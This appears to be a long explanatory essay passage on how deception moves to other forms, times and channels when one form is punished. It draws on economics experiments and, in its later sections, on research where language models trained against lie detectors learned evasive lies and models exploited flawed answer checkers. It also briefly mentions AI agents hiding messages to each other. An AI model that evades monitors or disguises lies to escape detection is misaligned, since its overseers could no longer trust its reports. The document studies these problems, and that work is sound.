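| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to about the level people reached without errors. When a partner's intention differed from the result, players responded to the intention 82% of the time, cooperating after an accidental defection and defecting after accidental cooperation.

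Some players still responded to the results. In the 3-point version, about 15% used a strategy that also punished repeated accidents. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked earning less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. In the 8-point version, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but had cooperated by accident. Players showed no sign of learning to ignore results as they gained experience. An agent that can prove its good faith may therefore still face some punishment.

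In this experiment, the computer showed players the true intention. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to rely on what others say they intended. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, studied that situation with 312 participants in Nottingham. Players again faced a one-in-eight chance of error, but now each sent a message stating their choice, and the message could be false.

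When cooperation cost 2 points and gave the partner 4, messages raised overall cooperation from 33% to 44%. When it gave the partner only 3, cooperation was 21% with messages and 25% without them, although visible intentions had almost doubled cooperation in the same game in the earlier experiment. Arechar and colleagues suggest that "I meant to cooperate" is credible only when players already have good reasons to cooperate. The published version of the study, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), reports that most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally.

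### When an excuse becomes something to lie about

A player who breaks a promise in Diplomacy can claim to have typed the wrong order. Players do make this mistake, but Wongkamjan and colleagues note that the claim is also a convenient lie for covering up a betrayal. If other players always accept the excuse, anyone willing to use it can break promises without penalty.

The fruit supplier has the same opportunity. Suppose it gains 2 by cheating, and a penalty of 2 for every breach would deter it. The penalty seems unfair when there really was a flood, so the buyer agrees to waive it for floods. If the buyer can't check whether there was a flood, every supplier that cheats will falsely report one and avoid the penalty. The waiver was meant to protect honest suppliers, but it also removes the deterrent to cheating and gives cheats a reason to lie.

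Governments face this problem when they negotiate trade agreements. Most agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend its obligations, for instance when a surge of imports threatens an industry. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004), governments agree on a low maximum tariff for normal times and a higher one for times of exceptional political pressure at home. Each government knows how much pressure it is under, but its partners do not. A government will always claim exceptional pressure, since doing so carries no penalty and gives it more freedom. The lower limit then never applies, and the escape clause is worthless.

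In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) show how a cost for using the escape clause can solve this problem. In their model, a government can keep the agreement, use the escape clause at a fixed cost, or break the agreement openly and lose all future cooperation. Suppose future cooperation is worth 9 to the government. Raising tariffs normally gains it 1, but in one year out of ten political pressure increases the gain to 12.

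Without an escape clause, the agreement collapses in the first bad year, because the government gains 12 by raising tariffs and loses only the 9 that the agreement is worth. If the government loses 3 each time it uses an escape clause, it keeps tariffs low in normal years, when raising them would gain it only 1. In a bad year it uses the clause to raise tariffs, then returns to the agreement. If the loss were only 0.5, the government would use the clause every year. If the loss were 10, the government would rather give up the agreement, which is worth only 9.

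The trade institution only has to check whether the government has paid and tell the other members, which is far easier than judging whether the political pressure was real. The right price depends on the harm to the other country. If it equals that country's loss, a government will use the clause only when it gains more than its partner loses.

When several excuses are available, governments have a reason to choose the one with the smallest penalty. A country that uses the main escape clause in the postwar trade rules must compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. It can avoid this by accusing the exporters of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries had used the anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970, while American industries and officials filed 92 petitions under the US escape clause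 between 1975 and 1990. The two figures cover different countries and periods, and some of the dumping was surely real, but the pattern fits the theory.

Bagwell and Staiger show that a waiting period can serve the same purpose as a payment. A government that uses the clause now can't use it again for some time, so it has a reason to save it for a real emergency. Under a World Trade Organization rule of this kind, a country that has protected an industry must normally wait at least as long as that protection lasted before protecting it again.

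A fee or a waiting period also burdens honest parties. If a supplier must pay 2 whenever it reports a flood, an honest supplier pays the same as one that cheats, so in practice the buyer is again penalizing every breach. The fee keeps the relationship going after a breach, but it doesn't help the buyer tell real floods from invented ones.

### Checking the excuse

Somebody has to investigate to tell a changed plan from bad faith. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyzes when this is worth the expense. In its model, one person's income varies by chance, and nobody else can see it without paying for an audit. The two parties to the contract agree in advance which claims will lead to an audit and how much that person will then pay.

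Suppose a borrower earns either 60 or 150. The lender wants to receive more in good years, but without an audit the borrower would always report 60. Any payment the lender accepts without an audit must therefore be the same whatever the borrower earned, say 100. A borrower who claims to be unable to pay this must submit to an audit. If the audit costs 5 and confirms an income of 60, the borrower might pay the lender 55. A borrower who earned 150 gains nothing by reporting 60, because the audit would reveal the true income.

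Ordinary debt works roughly this way, with bankruptcy proceedings as the audit. Townsend also uses the model to explain why insurance policies leave small losses to the customer: verifying them isn't worth the cost. In both cases, the parties verify only claims that would excuse someone from the standard terms.

The parties don't have to verify every claim. Townsend shows that random audits can make both better off than a fixed rule about which claims to check. In the fruit example, a supplier who cheats and invents a flood gains 2. If the buyer investigates one flood report in four and charges a penalty of 8 for a false one, the expected penalty is also 2, which is enough to deter cheating. If real floods affect 10% of deals and nobody cheats, the buyer has to investigate only 2.5% of deals, and honest suppliers pay no penalty.

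Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. If it doesn't, the investigator is another imperfect monitor. Suppose an investigation exposes 80% of invented floods but wrongly rejects 10% of real ones. The penalty then has to rise to 10 to keep the expected penalty for inventing a flood at 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2. An honest supplier that loses its delivery to a flood now also faces an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.25, because the investigation may wrongly reject its claim.

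## What forms does deception take once one form is punished?

If a buyer investigates only floods, a supplier that can no longer get away with inventing one may blame a sick driver instead. The penalty then changes the supplier's deception, but the buyer may be no better off.

Deception can take several other forms once one form is punished. Suppose a dealer wants to sell a delivery van whose gearbox failed in June. For the first week of the negotiation, the buyer uses software to check the dealer's written statements about the van's condition, and their agreement sets a fine for false ones. The dealer knows this and still wants the buyer to think the gearbox is sound.

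| What changes | What the dealer does |
|---|---|
| Time | Waits until the second week, when the software has stopped running, and then writes that the gearbox is sound |
| Form: omission | Describes the engine and tires at length and leaves out the gearbox |
| Form: vagueness | Writes that the van has been "well looked after" |
| Form: misleading truth | Writes that the van passed its inspection in March, before the gearbox failed |
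| Form: false ignorance | Writes that it doesn't know the van's repair history |
| Subject | Admits the gearbox problem and lies about how many other buyers are interested |
| Channel | Claims on the phone that the gearbox is sound |
| Audience | Makes the claim to the buyer's business partner, whose messages nobody checks |

A dealer who moves a lie to a different time, subject, channel or audience is still lying, and the buyer could catch the lie by checking more. Omissions, misleading truths and most vague claims contain no false statement, so even a perfect lie detector that read every message would not flag them. Pretending not to know something is a lie, but to prove it the buyer would have to show what the dealer knew.

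The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy similarly shifted the timing of its deception and broke its agreements late in the game. AI agents can also move deception to another channel by hiding messages to each other in text that looks ordinary.

### Penalties when one deception can replace another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic model of such shifts. In their model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. When the employer pays for a measured task, the worker loses pay by spending time on the others, and so neglects them. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, has a reason to drop lessons that no test covers.

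Penalties work in the same way. Suppose that over a year the dealer tells *x* lies and makes *y* misleading omissions, and earns

12(*x* + *y*) − *x*² − *y*² − *xy*.

The squared terms mean that each further lie or omission adds less than the one before. The last term means that lies and omissions partly substitute for each other, so a dealer who lies a lot gains less from omissions. Without a penalty, the dealer does best with four lies and four omissions. If every lie carries an expected penalty of *p*, the best choice becomes *x* = 4 − 2*p*/3 lies and *y* = 4 + *p*/3 omissions.

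| Expected penalty per lie | Lies | Omissions | Total | Harm to buyers if a lie costs them 1 and an omission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

For every two lies that the penalty prevents, the dealer adds one omission. The amount of displacement depends on the last term in the formula. If that term were removed, lies and omissions would be independent, and the penalty would reduce lies without adding omissions. If it were 2*xy*, they would be perfect substitutes, and even a small penalty would turn every lie into an omission.

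In this example, the number of deceptions falls but buyers lose more, because omissions are three times as harmful as lies. The penalty would help buyers if an omission did less than twice as much harm as a lie. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can similarly explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good, objective measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

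The formula takes the dealer's gains from deception as given, but in practice they depend on what buyers believe. Buyers who know a detector is checking the dealer's statements will more readily trust the ones it doesn't flag.

### Does a better detector make speakers more honest?

Game theorists' answers differ depending on what they assume about the speaker. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) summarizes a 2018 model by Dziuda and Salas in which the speaker always wants to seem as good as possible and the listener catches a lie with a fixed probability. In the model's equilibrium, only the worst speakers lie.

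Suppose a machine's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect. The seller knows the true quality and states a figure, which may be false. A detector catches half of all false figures and never flags a true one.

Sellers with machines below 40 then claim a figure above 60. If the detector flags the claim, the buyer concludes that the quality is below 40 and pays the average for such machines, 20. If it doesn't, the buyer can't tell the liar from an honest seller with a good machine, and pays 60. A liar can therefore expect 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40, and a seller whose machine is worth more than that does better by being honest.

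Sellers whose machines are worth between 40 and 60 tell the truth and receive full value. Those with machines worth more than 60 also tell the truth but receive only 60, because so many liars imitate them. If the detector catches 90% of lies, only sellers with machines worth less than about 15 lie, and honest sellers receive full value up to about 85. Better detection therefore reduces lying and helps the honest sellers whom liars imitate.

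*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025; first circulated in 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the speaker commits in advance to a reporting policy that the listener knows, rather than deciding case by case whether to lie. A manufacturer with a well-known sales script is a rough example.

Suppose one machine in three is good, and the buyer will buy if the chance of getting a good one is at least 50%. The manufacturer wants to sell every machine. Without a detector, its best policy is to call all the good machines and half of the bad ones good. Half of the machines it calls good are then actually good, which is just enough to persuade the buyer.

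Now the buyer gets a detector that catches a quarter of all lies. If the manufacturer kept its old policy, a recommendation without a flag would be right 57% of the time, more than the buyer needs. The manufacturer can afford to recommend more bad machines until the figure is back at 50%. Min and Ederer's formulas give these results:

| Lies the detector catches | Bad machines described as good | Good machines described as bad | Machines sold | Buyer's decisions that are right |
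|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 53% | 80% |

Two machines in three are bad, so a buyer who never bought anything would also be right 67% of the time. The detector therefore does not help this buyer until it catches more than half of all lies, and until then each improvement only leads to more lying.

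In the last row, the manufacturer tells an odd lie by calling its good machines bad. It does this to use the detector as evidence of quality, since a flag on the claim "this machine is bad" proves that the machine is good. If no flag appears, the machine still has a 50% chance of being good, and the buyer takes it.

In this model, a manufacturer caught lying loses only the sale. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a speaker who disliked being caught would face a trade-off that works largely against their result, and a fine should have a similar effect. The result also depends on how firmly the policy binds the speaker. If the manufacturer in the example had to follow its policy only a third of the time, the buyer would benefit from a detector at first. But once the detector caught more than 25% of lies, the buyer would do only as well as without it, until it caught more than 50%.

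Both models assume that the speaker's interests conflict with the listener's. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) considers speakers whose interests partly match the listener's, such as an engineer who recommends a slightly larger machine than the client needs. Complete honesty is then possible even if the listener detects fewer than half of all lies. But if speakers can make only precise statements, complete honesty is possible only when detection is perfect or falls within an intermediate range. Balbuzanov shows that if vague statements are allowed, complete honesty is possible with any sufficiently accurate detector.

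Speakers can therefore be vague without being evasive. Sadakane and Tam reach a similar conclusion in a model in which each check lowers the listener's payoff. In the equilibrium that is best for the listener, the best speakers make precise and true claims, the worst imitate them, and the listener checks these claims at random. Speakers in the middle make a vague but true claim, which the listener never checks. Forcing them to be precise would require checks that the listener would lose more from than it gained.

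In that equilibrium, the information the listener gains from checking is worth exactly what the checks cost. The listener benefits only because the threat of a check keeps speakers in the middle of the quality range from lying. Sadakane and Tam also find that checking whether a claim is true can work better than finding out the true quality, even when both cost the same. A seller of middling quality who is caught lying looks like the worst kind of seller, whereas a check that revealed the true quality would leave that seller no worse off than if they had been honest.

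Investigators may treat vagueness as a warning sign. In *Lie detection*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) analyze an interview method based on the observation that truth-tellers give precise details, while liars sometimes stay vague because details are easier to check.

### Evasive answers and misleading truths

Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017), in *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, tested what happens when a fine applies to only one form of deception. A sender advised a receiver and could gain by misinforming them. Some senders had no information, so "I don't know" was a believable answer. The researchers varied whether senders could give this answer and whether a direct lie brought an automatic fine. They did not fine false claims of ignorance, which are hard to disprove outside the laboratory.

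When senders could only tell the truth or lie directly, the fine made them more truthful. When they could also feign ignorance, many switched to that, and the fine no longer increased truth-telling. Khalmetski and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, in which senders could stay silent. The threat of punishment made silence somewhat more common but did not increase truth-telling.

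Khalmetski and colleagues' explanation is that feigning ignorance troubles people less than lying outright, and participants in a follow-up survey did judge direct lies more severely. Their model predicts that if both felt equally bad, nobody would feign ignorance unless the fine was large enough to eliminate direct lying. With a smaller fine, it predicts that people who stopped lying would tell the truth instead.

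Negotiators can also mislead each other without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to mislead, and reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it. Many negotiators preferred paltering to lying. According to Time, more than half of the business executives in one of the studies admitted to paltering.

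Paltering was profitable but risky. City A.M.'s *This kind of lie can boost profits in a negotiation* describes simulated negotiations among 300 people in which researchers told some buyers to palter and others to be truthful. The palterers earned an average of $1.6 million more in one simulation and $2.4 million more in another with higher stakes. But Rogers and colleagues found that paltering made negotiations more likely to break down and damaged the palterer's reputation. They also found that people judged it especially harshly when it was used to answer a direct question.

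In one of the experiments, a buyer hid commercial plans and a large budget. Fradera reports in a summary for the British Psychological Society that once the truth came out, participants judged paltering (misleading someone with true statements) to be as bad as lying, and did not want to deal again with a buyer who had done either. A rule that fines only false statements would not cover paltering, but the other side may still punish the palterer if it finds out.

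These experiments show that people like to palter, but not that punishing lies makes them do it more. Harvard later found that Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paper, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies, so independent evidence matters more here. In one such study, *Deceptive Communication* (2021), senders also preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth. They wanted to avoid both deceiving others and looking deceptive.

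The evidence for language-model agents is indirect, because the participants in these studies were all people and the explanations rest largely on how lying feels to them. Kimi-K2-Thinking was vague before it defected in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. The vagueness looks deliberate, but one game cannot show that a penalty for lying would make such behavior more common. Training that penalizes only flagged lies could produce the same shift to other forms of deception, even in a model that feels no discomfort about lying.

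### Unchecked costs and unwatched days

Firms' tax returns are some of the clearest evidence of displacement from one subject to another. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied how firms responded when Ecuador's tax authority notified them that their reported revenue didn't match information from other sources. Most firms didn't respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, and when the notice included the authority's own estimate, they matched that estimate.

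But firms pay tax on profit, and Carrillo and colleagues found that for every extra dollar of revenue firms reported, they also reported 96 cents more in costs. A firm that admitted to another $100,000 in sales would thus report only $4,000 more in profit, so tax collection barely rose.

Some of the added costs may have been genuine, since a firm that conceals sales has reason to conceal the purchases behind them. Either way, the authority could check reported sales but not reported costs, so correcting the sales figure did little to raise the total tax. Carrillo and colleagues expect such cross-checks to become more effective as they cover more transactions and as authorities get better at checking the rest of the return.

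*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) examines a customs reform in the Philippines that tightened enforcement against one method of avoiding import duties. The reform applied only to shipments from some countries, so Yang could use shipments from other countries to estimate what would have happened without it. Importers used the targeted method less, but many switched to another. The shift was larger for products with higher tariffs, where importers had more to gain from evading the reform.

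Yang could not reject the possibility that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. This does not show that it did, because a modest decline might be too small to distinguish from chance. But it does mean that a drop in the targeted method was poor evidence that importers had become more honest.

Pollution monitoring in the United States shows displacement to unmonitored days. Under the Clean Air Act, some monitoring sites operate every day, while others run on a predictable schedule, typically once every three, six or 12 days (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality at monitored locations on and off the six-day schedule.

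The air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Nothing obvious would make weather or traffic follow a six-day cycle, and Zou attributes the difference to polluters briefly cutting emissions on monitored days. The pattern was strongest when pollution was high and a city was most at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

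Polluters made no false statements in this case. The readings were accurate for the days they covered, but they gave a misleading picture of the other days. A negotiator who knows when the other side reviews messages could mislead in the same way by being candid only on those days.

### When enforcement reduces the total

Displacement can also be partial or temporary. *Dual-Edged Benefits of Drug Policing* uses a 2001 heroin shortage in Australia and 25 years of monthly postcode-level data to estimate how drug enforcement affects crime. Crime rose by 8.4% in the first month. It then fell by about 1% every 13 months, and by 2019 it was roughly 23% lower as a result of the shortage. With only the first month of data, enforcement would have appeared to backfire. Drug crime differs greatly from broken promises, but short experiments on deception could also mistake a temporary effect for a lasting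 one.

Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2017), in *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game*, found that punishment made people more honest overall. In their game, a receiver chose among three options without seeing the payoffs. A sender who knew the payoffs recommended one option as the best for the receiver. In the most tempting version, an honest recommendation gave the sender €5 and the receiver €15, while a successful lie reversed the two amounts. In some groups, receivers who discovered a lie could severely penalize the sender at no cost to themselves.

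Senders were substantially more honest when receivers could punish them, though the effect was smaller when senders had a lot to gain from lying. Honesty did not differ significantly between cases where receivers always learned the truth and cases where they learned it only half the time. Behnk and colleagues had expected more lying in the second case, and suggest that people dislike the thought of being punished as well as the loss itself. Alternatively, the penalty may have been large enough to deter most senders even with half the chance of detection.

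The groups without punishment came from an earlier experiment, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Unlike the senders in Khalmetski and colleagues' experiment, Behnk and colleagues' senders had no safe way to deceive, because they had to recommend something and any false recommendation risked punishment. One false recommendation would have given both players equal but low payoffs. Senders often made it when nobody could punish them, but almost never when receivers could.

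Behnk and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments, several of which found that punishment did not reduce deception. In those studies, punishing a liar was expensive for the victim or cost the liar little. Weak enforcement can look like displacement because deception continues in both cases.

Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, measured safe and risky lies separately. In each of 27 rounds, a participant acting as a project manager saw three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star. The manager told an investor how many stars there were, and the investor decided whether to invest. Both then saw one of the three cards, drawn at random. A blank card exposes a manager who claimed three stars, but a claim of two fits either result. A manager with fewer than two stars can therefore claim two without risk of exposure.

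Some managers met a new, randomly chosen investor in every round, while others kept the same one throughout. Being caught lying was costly for managers with a lasting partner, because investors often stopped investing with them afterward.

| Stars the manager saw | Stars the manager claimed | New partner each round | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (true) | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| 0 | 1 or 2 (never exposed) | 45.1% | 41.5% |
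| 0 | 3 (always exposed) | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1 (true) | 28.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 2 (never exposed) | 44.4% | 46.3% |
| 1 | 3 (exposed two times in three) | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2 (true) | 64.8% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 3 (exposed one time in three) | 34.6% | 16.3% |

Tergiman and Villeval conclude that people hid their lies better by replacing detectable lies with deniable ones, but their figures suggest that most of the detectable lies gave way to the truth and that reputation had no effect on the deniable ones. Among managers with one star, claims of three stars, the detectable lie, fell by 23 percentage points and true claims rose by 22, while the deniable lie hardly changed. The share of all announcements that were untrue fell from 50.4% to 30.5%.

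The lies that remained were much harder to find. If each hand came up as often as chance predicts, the cards exposed a lie in about 14% of rounds with changing partners and about 3% with a lasting partner. Anyone who judged the managers by their exposed lies would think lying had fallen by four-fifths, when it had fallen by two-fifths.

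## Does training against a lie detector teach honesty or evasion?

The managers in that experiment could work out in advance which lies the cards might expose. A language model in training doesn't need to work this out, because it learns from its rewards. If a lie detector influences the rewards, the model may learn to tell the truth or to tell lies that the detector misses.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether training against a lie detector makes a model honest or evasive. Developers often train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, but a plausible lie can fool those people. Experts would catch more lies, but paying them to check every answer would cost too much. A detector could pick out suspicious answers for experts to review, but it would also give the model an incentive to avoid being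 flagged.

### The detector and the labelers

For their experiment, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation gives an AI assistant a role and some facts, at least one of which it might want to hide. A user then asks a question, which is paired with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because a filter failed, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says the system has been working normally.

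The researchers used 5% of the conversations to train a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept another 5% for testing and used the remaining 58,500 for training. The probe caught about 68% of the lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. They could compare detectors with different true positive rates by moving the probe's threshold.

They simulated the human labelers with a fixed rule. Cheap labelers prefer the lie unless the detector flags it, and experts, who see every flagged answer, prefer the truth. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a labeler prefers an answer with reward *A* to one with reward *B* is

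*e*ᴬ / (*e*ᴬ + *e*ᴮ).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, but their formula gives 12%.) Undetected lies still earn the highest reward.

### Learning from attempts or from fixed pairs

The researchers compared two training methods. In one, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question, eight in this case. A separate reward model, trained on the labelers' choices, scores the answers, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If one of the eight is a lie that scores well, the model will tell more lies like it.

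In DPO (direct preference optimization), the model doesn't write any answers during training. The algorithm takes pairs of answers the labelers have already judged and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The model can learn that labelers tend to prefer the truth, but it can't try a new way of lying and get a score for it.

Both methods also penalize the model for drifting too far from a reference model, which is a copy saved before this stage of training. After training, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers to new questions were deceptive. It agreed with human judgments 91% of the time. These are the results for three of the trained models on 100 questions:

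| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the detector caught | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Models trained with GRPO were mostly honest when the detector was highly accurate, but more than 85% of their answers were deceptive once its true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, but it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, so GRPO could make it either much more honest or much more deceptive.

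### Why the average detection rate is misleading

By the deterrence condition, most of these detectors should have been good enough. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, and detection lowers its reward by 3, from 2 to −1. False alarms don't hurt honest answers, because an expert reviews them and gives them the usual reward. If the detector catches a lie with probability *t*, the lie earns on average

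2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

Cundy and Gleave use an equivalent formula for a model that cannot fool the detector. A lie earns 2 − 3*t* on average, where *t* is the detection rate, and the truth earns 1. They don't calculate the break-even point, but the truth should earn more whenever *t* exceeds one third. At a detection rate of 70%, a lie earns −0.1 on average. Yet GRPO produced overwhelmingly deceptive models at detection rates about twice the break-even point.

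The calculation fails because *t* is an average over the lies in the dataset, and the model can tell different ones. Suppose a model initially tells the truth in 80% of its answers, a plain lie in 14% and a disguised lie in 6%. The detector catches 95% of plain lies and 10% of disguised ones, or about 70% of all lies. On average, a plain lie then earns −0.85, the truth 1 and a disguised lie 1.7. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the frequency of an answer relative to one that earns a point less.

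| Rounds of training | Truth | Plain lies | Disguised lies | Lies the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 14% | 6% | 70% |
| 1 | 85% | 4% | 10% | 34% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 54% | under 0.1% | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | under 0.1% | 91% | 10% |

The detector doesn't change, but the share of lies it catches falls from 70% to 10%. Training first eliminates the lies the detector catches, so the model becomes more honest for a while. The model then learns to tell disguised lies instead of the truth. An average detection rate measured before training therefore overstates how well the detector will deter a model that trains against it. To make honesty the best policy, the detector would have to catch more than a third of even the best-disguised lies the model can discover.

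If experts checked answers at random instead, every lie would face the same risk whatever its wording, and the average rate would be the right one to use. But random checking would take more expert work. Cundy and Gleave consider a case where 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and a detector trained on 300 of those lies catches 80% of the others, with a false positive rate of 5%. Training this detector and reviewing everything it flags takes about 18,000 expert judgments. If experts spread that many judgments over the answers at random, they would check only 15%, and the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 0.45 = 1.55, more than for the truth. They would have to check more than 40,000 answers to make lying less rewarding than telling the truth. With the detector, the average reward for a lie is −0.4, but only as long as the model doesn't learn to evade it.

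### Random mistakes and exploitable mistakes

An experiment on arithmetic isolates the effect of selection. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, and built deliberate errors into the program that checked their answers. When the errors were random, such as accepting one wrong answer in five, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker.

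Other checkers accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. One accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and their accuracy stopped improving. Another accepted any answer containing a certain word. With one word, the models still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but with another, they picked up a habit that ruined their arithmetic and reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

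The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers, and that one error pattern did more damage than another with a strictly higher error rate. Their models made arithmetic mistakes rather than telling lies, but a checker that accepts wrong answers poses the same problem as a detector that misses lies. A model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes if they depend on what it writes, but not if they occur at random.

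### Why accurate detectors still produced honest models

A detector that catches 95% of lies still misses some, so a model could in principle learn to tell only those. One reason this didn't happen is that the training data contained too few undetected lies. Of its 58,500 lies, about 17,500 go undetected at a detection rate of 70%, but only about 2,900 at 95%. The reward model has to learn from these examples which lies the labelers will accept, and the main model can exploit only what the reward model has learned.

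Cundy and Gleave checked this with a stronger reward model, which learned from the actual rewards instead of the labelers' choices. It recognized about 55% of undetected lies when the detection rate was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Over the same range, the share of deceptive answers fell from about 90% to about 25%. They doubt that the modest decline in recognition could fully explain this large a fall in lying. But training favors whichever answer scores higher, even by a little, so a small drop in the estimated reward for a disguised lie can reverse the outcome if it puts the lie below the truth.

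The stronger reward model also made the problem worse. With it, the trained models became honest only when the detection rate exceeded about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. Elsewhere, the paper puts the standard model's turning point at 70 to 75%, so these figures are approximate. A detector that is accurate enough today may therefore be too weak once developers have better reward models.

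DPO was safer because it learns from fixed pairs. Combining the two preference rates shows that labelers prefer the lie in 73% of pairs if the detector catches nothing, and in 12% if it catches everything. At a detection rate of 82%, they prefer it in about 23%. If a model can't distinguish the lies that will pass, it learns only that labelers usually prefer the truth, which they do whenever the detection rate exceeds about 38%. The DPO-trained model in the table above, which lied in 15% of its answers, fits this pattern. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO may be largely unable to tailor answers to the detector. Because of the same limitation, DPO usually improves models less than methods that train them on their own attempts.

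### How the drift penalty works

The penalty for drifting from the reference model can also prevent evasion. GRPO maximizes

reward − *β* × drift,

where drift measures how much more likely the model's answers have become than they were under the reference model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power of its reward divided by *β*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

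Suppose the reference model tells a disguised lie once in 1,000 answers and otherwise tells the truth. As before, the lie earns 1.7 and the truth earns 1.

| Strength of the penalty, *β* | How much training multiplies the odds of lying | Disguised lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 million | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 33 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.4% |

The lie earns more reward than the truth in every row, but a strong penalty keeps the model from telling it often. A more honest reference model also reduces lying. If the reference model told such lies only once in 100,000 answers, they would make up about 1% of the trained model's answers at a *β* of 0.1, compared with 52% in the table.

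Cundy and Gleave found a similar pattern with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. When *β*, the strength of the penalty, was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and deception fell toward zero as *β* rose. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. At the weakest setting, the answers were deceptive but all followed the same stilted template, which a human reader would soon notice, while at the default setting of 0.1 the answers were varied and fluent. Cundy and Gleave also question whether developers of the largest models would accept a strong penalty, since those developers have been using weaker ones to train models that reason at length.

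### Lowering the threshold after training

Some evasive answers could still be distinguished from honest ones. The GRPO model that lied in 93% of its answers had trained against a detector with a true positive rate of 57%. Almost all of the model's answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above typical truthful answers, because training had lowered the scores only enough to avoid detection. With a lower threshold, the same detector could have caught many of these lies.

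A lower threshold also flags more honest answers. This matters little when 93% of a model's answers are lies. But the DPO model's answers also had elevated scores, and about 85% of them were truthful, so lowering the threshold for that model would have flagged many truthful answers. A developer who doesn't know how often the model lies can't tell from the scores alone which case applies. Having an expert review a small random sample would help the developer find out, because the model can't influence which answers the expert sees.

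The detector in this experiment always read the original model's activations as that model processed the trained model's answers. The trained model could evade it only by writing different answers, because changes to its own activations had no effect on the score. If a detector read the activations of the model in training, that model could also learn to evade it by changing those activations.

### What happens with larger models

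Cundy and Gleave fully trained models from only one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on a single dataset. Their simulated labelers followed a fixed rule and didn't reward answers for being useful. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the given facts, so a model that switched to misleading but true statements could have appeared more honest than it was.

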